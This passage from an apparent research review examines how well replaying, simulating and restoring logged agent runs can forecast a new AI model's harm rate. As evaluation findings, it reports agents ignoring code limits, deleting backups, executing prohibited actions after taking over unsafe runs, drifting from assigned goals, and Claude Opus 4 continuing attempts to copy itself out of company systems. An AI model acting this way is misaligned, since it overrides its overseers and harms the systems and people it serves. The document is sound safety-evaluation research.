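- It had a container with the code as it stood at the time, including files that the employee had not yet saved to version control. It could run commands there if they needed no network or outside system.
- It could search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, to learn what a given tool's output usually looks like.
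- It could query read-only versions of network services.

The method therefore combines several of the rules in the table. It also runs some commands for real, so a test suite failure in the container is not simulated. The language model's guesses matter most for calls that involve systems outside the code, such as a request to delete a virtual machine.

Williams and colleagues tested realism with a discriminator, a GPT-5.4 model prompted to spot simulations. It received a shared prefix and two continuations in random order, one original and one simulated. The discriminator mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the team tested separately improved the result, and the gains appeared to be additive.

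### What does 49.5% show?

The rise from 11.6% is good evidence that the aids remove obvious signs of simulation. The discriminator could usually identify the cruder version, so it wasn't just guessing. Williams and colleagues also strengthened the test by improving the instructions for the simulator and the discriminator in turn over eight rounds.

But the simulator and the discriminator were both GPT-5.4, and a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes. A different model, or an engineer who knows the company's systems, might do better. The discriminator could also average near 50% without finding every pair hard to tell apart, by identifying the simulation in half the pairs and confidently choosing the wrong run in the other half. The two continuations also came from different models, so some of the discriminator's choices may reflect how GPT-5.5 behaves rather than the quality of the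 tool responses.

Even a perfect discriminator would not show whether the responses were *accurate*. In the storage example, "7 snapshots deleted" and "4 snapshots are locked" are both realistic, but the storage system would have returned only one of them. Which one depends on a setting that may not appear in the prefix, the code or the original run. If it doesn't, the discriminator cannot check which response is accurate.

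A simulator can estimate an average without getting every response right. If half of a company's storage systems lock recent snapshots, a simulator that reports locks half the time could still produce the correct overall rate of damage. This requires knowing how often the locks are on. The records of past calls might help, but they contain few examples of commands that agents rarely run, which include many of the most dangerous ones.

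Rare commands also have almost no effect on the discriminator's score. If one run in 1,000 contained a dangerous call and the discriminator recognised the simulation in every such run, the 49.5% would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points. If the simulator described the call's consequences wrongly but plausibly, the score might not change.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path. The simulator can copy recorded answers while the models agree, but it has to rely on its other aids after they diverge. A score for ordinary coding runs may therefore be a poor guide to the runs in which GPT-5.5 did something GPT-5.4 would never have done. Separate scores for runs that departed early and runs that stayed close to the original would help show how quickly realism declines.

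### Were the GPT-5.5 forecasts checked?

A more direct test is to compare the predicted rate of misbehaviour with the real one. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 by having it continue prefixes of its own runs with simulated tools. The rates for different kinds of misalignment were similar to those in real internal use. This is better evidence than the discriminator's score, because the rate of misbehaviour is what a developer wants to forecast. But it is an easier case, since a new model would probably depart further from GPT-5.4's runs than GPT-5.4 itself does.

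The forecasts for GPT-5.5 come without later measurements, and OpenAI then changed its simulation in ways that ruled out a fair comparison. The 49.5% result involves GPT-5.5, so it comes with no evidence that those forecasts were right.

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes an earlier version of the simulator. When the discriminator compared original runs with simulated ones, it picked the original in 52.5% of pairs. GPT-5.5 appeared slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the misaligned behaviour was of low severity. On OpenAI's severity scale from 0 to 4, level 3 behaviour occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and neither reached level 4. At that rate, even 120,000 runs per model would contain only about 12 examples of level 3 behaviour, too few to detect an increase much smaller than a doubling.

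Some of the increases involved GPT-5.5 treating existing work as its own, ignoring limits on which code it could change, or acting when the user had only asked a question. An evaluator can often recognise such behaviour from the request and the agent's action, without knowing what the action led to. The severity rating probably depends more on the simulator, because a deletion looks worse when it is followed by a report of lost data than by a message about locks.

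OpenAI calls these results an "additional signal" about the risk of using the model internally, not a direct measure of its safety for outside customers. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the company's later monitoring. This supports using the method to compare two models, but doesn't show that the simulated tools returned what the real ones would have.

### Firefly's cache

Another approach is to reuse real outputs wherever possible and refuse most other calls. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for training and testing agents on tools from 240 public servers. The researchers first had a strong model explore the live tools and stored every call with its output. During training and testing, the agent uses this cache instead of contacting the live servers.

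If a call exactly matches a stored one, the software returns the stored output. Otherwise it gives the most similar stored calls to a language model. The model can return a stored output if the calls mean the same thing, for example if they differ only in whether a search term is plural. It can write a new response if they differ in a minor detail, such as the file format. If the meaning differs, it returns an error.

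Lu and colleagues report that 78.9% of the responses reaching the agent were exact copies of real outputs. That figure leaves out the refused calls.

| What the software did | Share of all 124,765 calls |
|---|---|
| Found an exact match and returned its output | 33.1% |
| Judged a stored call equivalent and returned its output | 18.4% |
| Wrote a new response | 13.8% |
| Returned an error | 34.7% |

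Of all the calls, then, 51.5% received a copy of a real output and more than a third received an error.

Lu and colleagues also kept only "stateless" tools, meaning that one call doesn't affect the next. In one of their tasks, the agent has to find out whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and looking up one domain doesn't change the other's registration date. A stored output can therefore remain correct after the agent takes a different path. The storage agent's `delete` would not have qualified, because it changes what every later `list` should return.

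Lu and colleagues argue that returning an error does little harm when a call falls outside the explored paths. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed substantially from the stored ones, compared with 13.8% in successful runs, so the errors seem to fall mostly on mistaken calls. But the same pattern would appear if the errors themselves caused some of the failures. Returning an error is also easier to defend in Firefly than in a safety replay, because each Firefly task has a known solution in the cache. In a safety replay, the unmatched calls include the new behaviour that the evaluator wants to study.

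The choice of simulator also affected the scores. Lu and colleagues retested 15 versions of their agent after replacing the language model that wrote responses and graded answers. One replacement lowered the average success rate by about 1 percentage point, and another raised it by 4.2. The agent's improvement during training looked much the same with each model. Since each replacement also changed the grader, the simulator may account for only part of the change in scores. Even so, comparisons between versions seem more reliable than absolute success rates, which a developer might need to compare with a fixed safety limit.

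### Two simulators, two rankings

Comparisons based on simulated responses can also fail. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents with simulated customers and tool responses. It compares simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that helps customers with card deliveries.

Their main simulator plans each conversation and keeps its tool responses consistent, so that a customer's record doesn't change between two lookups unless the agent has acted. It identified the same best and worst versions as the real data, and its failure scores correlated with the real ones at 0.74. With only four versions, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. A developer who had only a simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the customers'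 messages and the tool responses, would have concluded that the best version was the worst. The two simulators differed in their simulated customers as well as their tool responses, so the tool responses may not be the reason for the error.

Alcobaça and colleagues also asked seven experts to tell real conversations from simulated ones, without showing them the tool calls. The experts took 15 of 50 simulated conversations for real. But a single conversation can look convincing even when the whole set is clearly unlike real use. Across all four versions, customers wrote at most 50 words in 89% of real conversations and in only 22% of simulated ones.

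Nubank uses the simulation to decide which agents to try on real customers, but doesn't rely on it to reproduce the bank's systems. Alcobaça and colleagues replace any tool that changes something with a simulated one, and say that side effects and lasting changes to the bank's systems "remain untested".

### Which claims survive?

A filled-in replay supports claims about what the new model *attempted* as long as every earlier response was either still valid or came from running the command. The wildcard meets this condition because the new model wrote it after reading the real list and retention policy. The condition also holds after a harmless detour, such as reading an extra file in a faithful copy of the code, because the recorded list of backups is still correct. After the wildcard, however, the recorded list at step 4 may be wrong, even though the model's call matches the recorded one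 exactly.

Anything the model does after an invented response is real behaviour in an invented situation. The evaluator can test how much the invented response matters by continuing the run with several plausible responses. Suppose the new model's final report fails to mention the wildcard in 60 of 100 continuations after "7 snapshots deleted", 55 of 100 after "4 snapshots are locked" and 58 of 100 after a request for confirmation. The evaluator can conclude that the model omits the wildcard more often than not, whichever of the three responses the real system would have given. If the counts were 60, 5 and 0, the conclusion would depend on which response the real system would have given.

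The real rate is a weighted average of the rates for the responses, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates, apart from sampling error. This range is often narrower than the worst-case bounds from the log alone. But the range is valid only if the evaluator's list includes responses close enough to the real one, and someone who knows the storage system may have to write that list.

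Claims about damage need more than simulated responses. An evaluator can count the files an agent deletes in a container that matches the original code. But if the agent deletes snapshots in a simulated storage system, the number lost comes only from the simulator's output.

The same goes for attacks. Suppose the new model finds a password in a configuration file and tries it on another company's server. The attempt is evidence of how the model behaves, but the simulator determines whether the login works and what the model finds inside. If the simulator accepts the password, the evaluator may report a theft of customer data that could never have happened, and if it rejects the password, the evaluator may not see what the model would have done with access. Running the simulation thousands of times would give a more precise estimate of how often the attack succeeds against the simulator, but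 would not show whether the real server accepts the password.

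## What can be concluded if the environment is restored and the new model runs on?

In branch-point replay, the new model receives real responses after its first deviation, and the evaluator can inspect the restored environment for damage. The reliability of the result depends on which step the evaluator chose to replay from and how closely the restored environment behaves like the original.

### Restoring a step and running from it

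An evaluator can restore the environment by loading a saved state or by re-executing the recorded actions in a fresh copy. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, combined the two methods to find where coding agents lose their chance of completing a task. Their software re-executed each failed run in a fresh container and saved the container at the start, at every fifth step up to step 50 and at every tenth step after that. To restart the agent from step 23, it loaded the state from step 20 and re-executed the next three steps.

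While the agent worked, Zhao and colleagues saved the container before every step whose risk score passed a fixed threshold. Each save took about 3 seconds, and 7,200 runs produced 16,456 saved states, which took up 441 GB. They later calculated that 6,332 of these states would have been enough to study harm under any retry gate with a threshold in the range they considered.

The environment must be restored along with the conversation. Chawla and Koul's "cut-point replay" executes chosen calls and returns recorded responses for the others, but returning a recorded response doesn't change the sandbox. If the replay returned the recorded response to the storage agent's deletion call and then executed the next `list`, the list would still show all seven snapshots.

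The evaluator has to decide how many steps the new model may take after the recorded prefix. Shen and colleagues allowed only what remained of the original 100 steps, and 31% of their continuations used them all. A slow model might run out of steps before it does any damage, or before it repairs the damage it has done.

To average out chance, Shen and colleagues ran eight continuations from each saved state, and 32 from the points that mattered most. As a check, they ran a second set of eight at 30 points. The two sets had the same success rate at 21 of the 30 points, but at 15 of those 21 the agent failed every time. At one of the other nine points, it succeeded six times out of eight in the first set and three times out of eight in the second.

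The logged model should get as many control branches as the new model, starting from the same state. If the new model loses a backup in 6 of 32 branches and the logged model in 5 of 32, the situation is dangerous for both, and there is little evidence that the new model is worse. In Gonuguntla's coding experiment, changing the model changed whether the agent solved the task in 5 of 358 branches, while the outcome changed in none of the 359 control branches. The five changes came from only three tasks, but the controls make it unlikely that chance or a faulty copy explains them all.

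### Where should the branch start?

If the evaluator branches at the first deviation, the new model has matched every earlier recorded action, so the branch continues a run that the new model could have produced on its own. Together with the runs in which the new model matches every recorded action or stops, these branches give its harm rate on the logged tasks from the first step.

A new model usually deviates so early that, even with the environment restored, the evaluator has to rerun almost the whole task. Zhao and colleagues found that their new model reproduced none of 99 runs, and they concluded that, without bounds or similar cases in the log, a release like this needs new runs from the start.

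Branching just before a risky step, such as a deletion, saves much more. If one run in 100 contains such a step, 50 branches cover as many dangerous moments as 5,000 ordinary runs would. But this gives a harm rate *per dangerous moment*, and the log shows only how often the logged model reached such moments, not how often the new model would. The rate also leaves out any danger the new model would create in runs that were harmless for the logged model.

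It can also be hard to tell from a transcript which step matters. Shen and colleagues had four language models read failed coding runs and name the first mistake. The models named 162 steps, and at 107 of them the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. Of the 162 steps, 43 came after the agent's chance was already below 15%, with 95% confidence. In one run, an ordinary file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before the search and in none of 32 from just after.

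These were failed tasks rather than harmful ones, and a different model might recover where the original agent could not. Still, an evaluator who branches at the first visible error may start too late to see whether the new model would have avoided it, so starting several steps earlier seems safer.

Gonuguntla branched at fixed fractions of the run, 30% and 70% of the way through. This is convenient for comparing candidate models, because it requires no judgement about what is risky and every model can start from the same states. But the result is an average over arbitrary moments, few of which may give the model any opportunity to cause harm.

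### Does the copy match the original?

Gonuguntla re-executed 11,702 recorded actions to prepare 708 branches. In 707 of the branches, every action gave the recorded return code, a number that indicates whether a command succeeded. Gonuguntla did not compare the commands' output. In the storage example, listing the backups returns the same code whether the system holds seven snapshots or four, so comparing return codes would not reveal the loss of three backups.

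The control branches provide some further evidence that the rebuilt containers mostly return the same output as in the recording. About half of the larger model's controls repeated every remaining recorded action while reading output from the rebuilt container. That would be surprising if the output often differed, at least on those tasks.

Shen and colleagues used a stricter check. After re-executing each step, they compared the output with the recording, ignoring values such as timestamps and temporary file names. They also compared a fingerprint of the state, covering the return code, the list of changed files and the exact code changes. Their method reconstructed 70 of 94 runs, and 72% of the runs of a second, weaker agent.

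In Zhao and colleagues' main test of the retry gates, all 3,961 continuations were valid, but the restoration checks covered only the files, so a server program that had crashed in the original run could be working again in the copy. In an earlier version of the experiment, none of 10 attempts to restore a later step passed the checks, so Zhao and colleagues kept the worst-case bounds for those runs.

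Sometimes there is no saved state to compare with. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rebuilds a user's workspace from the log of a coding session. Software agents recover the files that appear in the log and fill gaps by inference or from public sources. They then repeat the recorded tool calls, and a language model scores from 0 to 1 how well each result matches the original. The agents repair the workspace and try again until the differences are gone or they reach a limit.

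The mean score was 0.9175, and reviewers accepted 82.6% of the workspaces. An average this high can still hide a serious fault. A run of 12 calls would score about 0.92 if 11 results were perfect and one was completely wrong, and the wrong one might be the retention policy. The repairs were also made for the same calls that determine the score, so the score may overstate how well the workspace would respond to other calls.

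All these checks have that weakness to some extent, because they compare the copy with what the recorded run revealed. The logged storage agent never tried to delete a recent snapshot, so repeating its actions cannot show whether the locks in the copy match the originals, and the effect of the new model's wildcard depends on those locks.

Shi and colleagues avoid one problem by starting the tested agent from the user's original request instead of partway through a run. Their results therefore cover how the agent handles the whole task, but their scores measure the quality of its work, not its safety.

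### What happens when an evaluator drops the mismatches?

Shen and colleagues dropped a run at the first mismatch so that no agent would continue from a state known to be wrong. They replaced it with another run of similar length that had ended the same way. But the results then describe only runs that can be restored, which may differ from the rest.

One reason is that longer runs have more chances to fail the check. If each step has a 0.5% chance of a mismatch, 90% of 20-step runs pass but only 61% of 100-step runs do. Replacing a dropped run with one of similar length largely corrects for this, but not for differences in what the agents were doing, since every replacement also had to pass the check.

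The dropped runs printed values that change from one execution to the next. Some of these changes probably did not affect the task, so dropping those runs wastes usable data. Other changes may come from programs that depend on timing, randomness or several processes running at once. For example, a storage run whose locks depend on the time of day could fail the check, and a careless deletion in that run could do unusual damage.

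An evaluator can report the dropped runs as unresolved instead of ignoring them. Suppose an evaluator restores 70 of 94 runs and the new model causes harm in 7 of them. The harm rate is 10% among the restored runs, but it could be anywhere from 7% to 33% among all 94.

### Reruns compared with live runs

Zhao and colleagues used their two retry gates to test whether reruns from restored states predict live behaviour. If a gate would have refused nothing in a recorded run, they took the outcome from the log. For the other runs, they loaded the state saved before the first command the gate would have refused, refused that command and let the agent continue. The results for the strict gate are below.

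| Group | Runs | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 4,271 | 387 |
| First refusal at the last step, so nothing follows | 92 | 23 |
| Continued from a restored state | 2,837 | 730 |
| Total | 7,200 | 1,140 |

The predicted harm rate is 1,140 / 7,200, or 0.158. Zhao and colleagues fixed this prediction, and the one for the lenient gate, before they read the results of the live runs.

| Gate | Predicted harm | Live harm |
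|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.279 | 0.288 |
| Strict | 0.158 | 0.165 |

Both predictions were within the margin of 0.015 set in advance. In two further tests, one with a weaker agent in the same sandbox and one with the airline agent, the predictions were within about 0.001 of the live rates.

Live harm was slightly higher than predicted in all four tests. For the lenient gate, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.003 to 0.014, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Only 14% of that gate's runs needed a rerun, so the overall difference of 0.008 corresponds to roughly 6 percentage points among the reruns. The restored runs may therefore have been noticeably less harmful than live ones, with little effect on the total.

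The reruns needed 31,706 calls to the agent's model, about half as many as a live test large enough to reach the right decision on both gates at least 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues calculated the size of that live test after seeing the results. The reruns also require an existing log, which took another 102,779 calls to create. The live test would have needed about half as many calls as the log and reruns combined.

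This experiment changed a gate but kept the same model, which continued its own runs. The log alone was enough to determine the outcome of 59% of the runs for the strict gate and 86% for the lenient one. Zhao and colleagues did not run their new model from restored states, so they have no estimate of how much harm it would cause. The accuracy of the restored files shouldn't depend on which model uses them next, but a new model may rely on parts of the environment that the logged model never touched. The savings would be much smaller for a model that departs from the recorded run immediately.

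### A clean start gives a different answer

Giving each model a clean environment would be easier than restoring the old one. Zhao and colleagues tested what this does in a relay between two copies of one agent. The first copy worked on a task for up to 7 steps. The second then continued in the same workspace for up to 8 steps, but could not read the first copy's conversation.

| How the second agent started | Share of runs in which it caused harm |
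|---|---|
| Live relay | 0.115 |
| Restored workspace | 0.118–0.119 |
| Clean workspace | 0.178 |

A clean start overstated the harm by more than half because it left out the first agent's changes to the files. Those changes may have reduced the harm because the first agent had often already completed the work that tempted the second to break the rules, but the totals aren't enough to confirm this. Restoring the workspace gave almost the same result as the live relay. The restored workspace's result is a range because two of the 1,600 runs had unknown outcomes.

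Restoration also preserved the correlation between the two agents' failures. Both caused harm in 8.5% of the live relays. Multiplying their separate harm rates would give only 2%, because that assumes the failures are independent. When Zhao and colleagues matched each restored run with the first agent's run on the same task, they got 8.4–8.5%.

The relay isolates the effect of the files, because the second agent inherited no conversation. It doesn't test what happens when a *different* model takes over.

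### Rerunning 50 of the 1,000 runs

In the invented log of 1,000 runs, 16 were known to be harmful and 200 continued differently, so the new model's harm rate was between 1.6% and 21.6%. Suppose the evaluator picks 50 of those 200 at random, restores each at its first deviation and lets the new model finish. Five of the 50 turn out to be harmful. With $\hat p$ for the share of harmful reruns, the estimate is

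$$\hat H = q_0 + m\hat p = 0.016 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.036$$

Fifty reruns have reduced a range of 20 percentage points to an estimate of 3.6%. The runs were selected at random because choosing the 50 most alarming would overstate the harm. Only five reruns were harmful, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful reruns is wide, at about 3–22%. This puts the overall rate between 2.3% and 6.0%, before allowing for sampling error in the log itself.

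Restoration error, written $\gamma$, adds to this uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues define it as the largest difference that restoration makes to the probability of any outcome. If $\gamma$ is 0.05, a true harm rate of 15% among the continuing runs could appear as 10%. But the reruns affect only a fifth of the total, so the overall estimate can shift by at most

$$m\gamma = 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$

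or one percentage point. Further reruns would reduce the sampling error but not this one. Suppose the evaluator reruns all 200 and finds 20 harmful. The estimate is still 3.6%, and an upper limit with 95% confidence is about 4.7%. A developer with a harm limit of 5% could approve the model if $\gamma$ were 0.01, because the allowance for restoration error would be only 0.2 percentage points. With $\gamma$ at 0.05, the upper limit would be 5.7%, and the developer could not.

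### When can no number of reruns settle the question?

Suppose the new model's true harm rate is 3.6% and the limit is 5%, a gap of 1.4 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove that reruns can't reliably establish that a model is below the limit if $m\gamma$ is at least as large as this gap. With 20% of runs unresolved ($m = 0.2$), this happens when $\gamma$ is at least 0.07.

For example, suppose one model causes harm in 10% of the continuing runs, and the copy is accurate. A second model causes harm in slightly more than 17% of them, which puts its overall rate of harm just above 5%, but faults in the copy hide seven percentage points of the 17%. The evaluator would find harm in about 10% of the reruns for both models, so any test that usually approves the first would usually approve the second, however many reruns it used.

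Restoration error must be much smaller to allow a verdict when the log resolves fewer runs. If all runs are unresolved, as they may be for a new model, an error of 0.014 is enough to prevent a verdict in this example. For the strict retry gate, estimated harm was 0.158 against a limit of 0.25, and 39% of runs continued, so a verdict would have been possible even with a restoration error of over 0.2.

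Comparing files does not give a value for $\gamma$, but an evaluator can roughly estimate it by running the logged model from many restored states and comparing the resulting harm with the harm logged after the same steps. But errors at different steps can cancel out in this comparison, and the logged model may not use the parts of the environment that the new model needs.

The comparison also needs many runs. Shen and colleagues compared restarts from step 0 with the original runs on five tasks, using eight runs of each kind per task. The restarts succeeded 14 times out of 40 and the original runs 18 times. The difference was not statistically significant on any task, but even four successes out of eight against none would not have been significant.

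### What usually cannot be restored

An agent's environment often includes other companies' computers and other people, which a container of files doesn't hold. Evaluators can replace some of these with stand-ins, but each missing part limits what they can conclude from the branch.

| Missing part | Claim that the branch cannot support |
|---|---|
| Live websites | How the model would have reacted to pages that the logged model never opened, including pages with hidden instructions from an attacker |
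| Third-party services | Whether a payment would have gone through, an attack would have worked or a provider could have recovered the deleted data |
| Other people's reactions | Whether somebody would have noticed the problem, refused permission or believed a false report |
| Credentials | How far the model could have got with a password or access token it found |
| Clocks | Whether an action that depends on a date or time limit would have been allowed, or would have done damage |

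Cutting off the network, as Shen and colleagues did, protects live systems but makes every download fail. The new model may then act differently than it would have with the file. Letting it reach today's websites doesn't reliably restore the original environment either, because the pages may have changed. Its requests could also have real effects.

Credentials are hard to restore because a careful developer doesn't leave them in a recording. Chawla and Koul's Chronicle removes secrets before it stores a recording, so a command that worked with the original token would fail in the restored environment. The evaluator can supply a harmless token that works only inside the sandbox and still see whether the new model uses a credential without permission.

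A wrong clock can reverse the verdict on the storage agent. If the evaluator restores the system a month after the recording and the copy uses the current date, all seven snapshots will have expired instead of three. The locks would no longer protect the recent snapshots, and the wildcard would comply with the policy if checked against that date. Setting the copy's clock back solves this, but may break logins and security certificates that depend on the current time. A restoration check that ignores timestamps, as Shen and colleagues' does, could miss the problem.

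People are probably the hardest part to replace. If the new model asks an employee whether it may delete all seven snapshots, the log contains no answer, because the logged model never asked. An evaluator can record that the new model asked before acting, but only a study with real employees could estimate whether the employee would have read the question carefully or approved it out of habit.

These gaps affect only the branches that reach them. The evaluator can log every call that leaves the restored environment and count the branch as unresolved from that point, unless harm has already occurred. If 10 of the 50 reruns were unresolved and another 5 were known to be harmful, the estimate for the 1,000 runs would become a range from 3.6% to 7.6%.

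## Does it matter that the new model inherits another model's history?

Even if an evaluator could restore everything, including the clock, the credentials and the people who answer questions, every branch would still begin in a situation that the logged model created. The new model might never have got into that situation, and the log may not contain the situations it would get into on its own. The new model also has to read a conversation in which another model made the decisions, and this can change what it does next.

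### Safer at every branch, riskier from the start

A new storage agent might make a full copy of the database before it deletes anything. This apparent precaution often fills the disk, and both the new model and the recorded one are more likely to delete the wrong snapshots when the disk is full. The evaluator starts every branch just before the deletion.

| Situation before the deletion | How often the logged model gets there | How often the new model gets there | Harm, logged model | Harm, new model |
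|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk has room | 98% | 70% | 2% | 1% |
| Disk is full | 2% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

The new model is half as likely as the logged model to cause harm in either situation. On the recorded runs, its harm rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or 1.4%, against 2.8% for the logged model. Deployed from the start, it would cause harm in 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% of runs, or 6.7%. That is more than twice the logged model's rate, though replay puts it at about half.

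Write $d(s)$ for how often a model reaches situation $s$ and $q(s)$ for how often it then causes harm. The two rates are

$$H_{\text{replay}} = \sum_s d_{\text{log}}(s)\,q_{\text{new}}(s), \qquad H_{\text{deployed}} = \sum_s d_{\text{new}}(s)\,q_{\text{new}}(s)$$

More branches would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but still wrong. To correct it, the evaluator would need to know that the new model fills the disk in 30% of runs, and branches that start after that point can't show this. If the logged model had never filled the disk, the evaluator wouldn't learn about the 20% either.

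Branching at the first deviation would avoid the error, usually at the cost of rerunning almost the whole task.

The replay rate is the right one to use if the company switches models while tasks are in progress, because the new model then takes over situations that the old one created.

### How large is the error in chat?

In the GPT-5.4 study by Williams and colleagues, using GPT-5.2's prefixes would have made the worst forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5, even with a perfect test environment. With an error that large, if the forecast were 40 cases per 100,000 turns, the real rate could be as low as 16 or as high as 100.

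The error could easily be larger for agents. In a chat, users write part of every prefix, and their questions probably don't change much from one GPT-5 model to the next. But in an agent run, nearly everything after the task is either an action by the model or a response to one.

Some of the mismatch comes from changes over time that are unrelated to the new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between one deployment and the next. This comparison is hard to interpret because the models' instructions changed during deployment, but the researchers suggest taking prefixes from the most recent conversations.

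They also warn that their results aren't evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances" (large jumps in what a model can do or has access to). Suppose the new storage agent can schedule its own scripts and the old one couldn't. No recorded run would include a script the agent had scheduled to delete snapshots every night, so no branch would start after such a script had run.

An agent developer with a working sandbox can measure the error from old prefixes before release, whereas OpenAI had to wait until GPT-5.4 was released. The new model can do some of the logged tasks from the start, and the evaluator can then branch from its runs as well as from the logged model's. If the new model causes harm in 2% of one set of branches and 8% of the other, the inherited situations clearly affect the measured rate of harm.

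### Inherited habits and goals

Gonuguntla notes that a model taking over a run also picks up the first model's style from the conversation, and says this needs more study. If the prefix contains `ls -la` twenty times, the new model may write `ls -la` even if it would normally write `ls -l`. This could partly explain why models agreed with the recording for longer after late swaps, since a longer prefix offers more examples to copy.

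A model can also pick up a goal from the history it inherits. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) simulated an investment fund where the agent was told to maximise profit, while news and stakeholder messages pushed it towards companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted away from the profit goal, while the newer models, starting afresh, showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the profit goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

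An evaluator who saw only the takeovers would blame Qwen3-235B for a failure it did not produce when it started from scratch. But these takeovers all continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, and the effect was very different in the second environment Menon and colleagues tried, a simulated emergency room.

The drift score also counts money that the earlier model had already invested. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old investments, and Menon and colleagues counted this as drift. Some of this drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently when the prompt explicitly said that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but not when the prompt was vaguer. A storage agent that takes over halfway has a similar problem if nobody has told it whether to restore snapshots that the previous model deleted by mistake.

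A model's own history can influence it just as strongly as another model's. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to require low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The logged model may likewise be following its own earlier choices, so a control branch doesn't remove the influence of the history.

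### Taking over an unsafe run

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared a direct request for something harmful with an unsafe run already under way. Their test, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 administrative and technical scenarios in a sandbox. Each has one prohibited action and one safe way to finish. The test counts harm only if the model under test executes the prohibited action itself.

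The model under test received a legitimate task, a direct request for the prohibited action, or a run to take over from another model. That other model, which had weakened refusals, had accepted the same harmful request, looked up the relevant facts and written the prohibited tool call, but the software had not yet executed it. The model under test was told only to continue.

| Model | Harm, legitimate task | Harm, direct request | Harm, takeover |
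|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 runs, one per scenario, but the changes mostly go in one direction. In nine scenarios, DeepSeek V4 Flash caused harm after the takeover but not after the direct request, and the reverse happened in none. For GLM-5.3, the counts were seven and zero. A model's refusal of a harmful request is therefore weak evidence that it would stop a harmful run it inherited.

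These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary replay. A recorded prefix normally ends with a tool's response, so the new model has to write the next action itself, whereas in RogueHandoff the harmful action was already written. When Wu and colleagues cut the histories short, DeepSeek V4 Flash caused no harm in 60 runs. GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of 60, all among the 22 runs where the shortened history ended with a complete tool call.

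However, DeepSeek V4 Flash's zero harmful runs don't show that it recovered, because it never completed the task safely. It timed out in 22 of the 60 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. An evaluator who counted only harm would have mistaken this for good behaviour.

Wu and colleagues suggest several explanations. The model may treat the earlier plan as already approved, or complete the next step without reconsidering the decision. The accurate facts in the history may also make the harmful action look justified. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the takeover changed all these factors at once. The histories also came from a single model, and nobody has checked how closely they resemble real failures.

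Models did better in a different test. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave them 500 invented agent runs containing serious misconduct, such as sabotaging research, and cut each run before a harmful message near the end. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 58%. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who recorded executed actions, because here another model graded a single response.

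Most models acknowledged the earlier misconduct in less than 10% of their responses, though Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 48%. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier test by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 generally kept trying to copy itself out of the company's systems when it believed it had already started. Anthropic described this as deference to "a past instance of itself".

A good history could have the opposite effect and make the new model look safer than it is. If the logged model read the retention policy before every deletion, the new model may copy the habit in a branch but skip the policy in its own runs. None of these experiments measures the size of this effect.

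### Do models notice that someone else wrote the history?

After the models had continued the invented runs, Wang and colleagues asked them whether they had written the earlier messages. In 88% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 said it had not. If a model behaves well because it recognises that the misconduct was planted, the test overstates how well it would behave after its own mistakes. But the researchers had no comparable misconduct that Claude Opus 4.5 had written itself, so they couldn't tell whether the model recognised that the history wasn't its own or would disown any bad behaviour, including its own.

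They reduced this problem by using harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text into the model's side of the conversation, a technique called prefilling, and this text argued for the option the model normally rejects. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text in 9–35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared, and never disowned its own text. With a stronger prompt, it identified 95% of inserted reasoning.

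The answers were less reliable on ordinary coding runs. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled almost every run as not its own, including most of the successful runs it had produced. GPT-5.2 was more likely to label a run as its own if the run had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 told its own coding runs from others fairly well, but did little better than guessing on chats.

Some clues came from the test software. When Inspect reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it added hidden formatting tags, which Claude Opus 4.5 cited as a reason to think another model had written them. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models said they had not written the messages. An evaluator can check for such clues by comparing the exact input in a replay with the input the model would receive in deployment.

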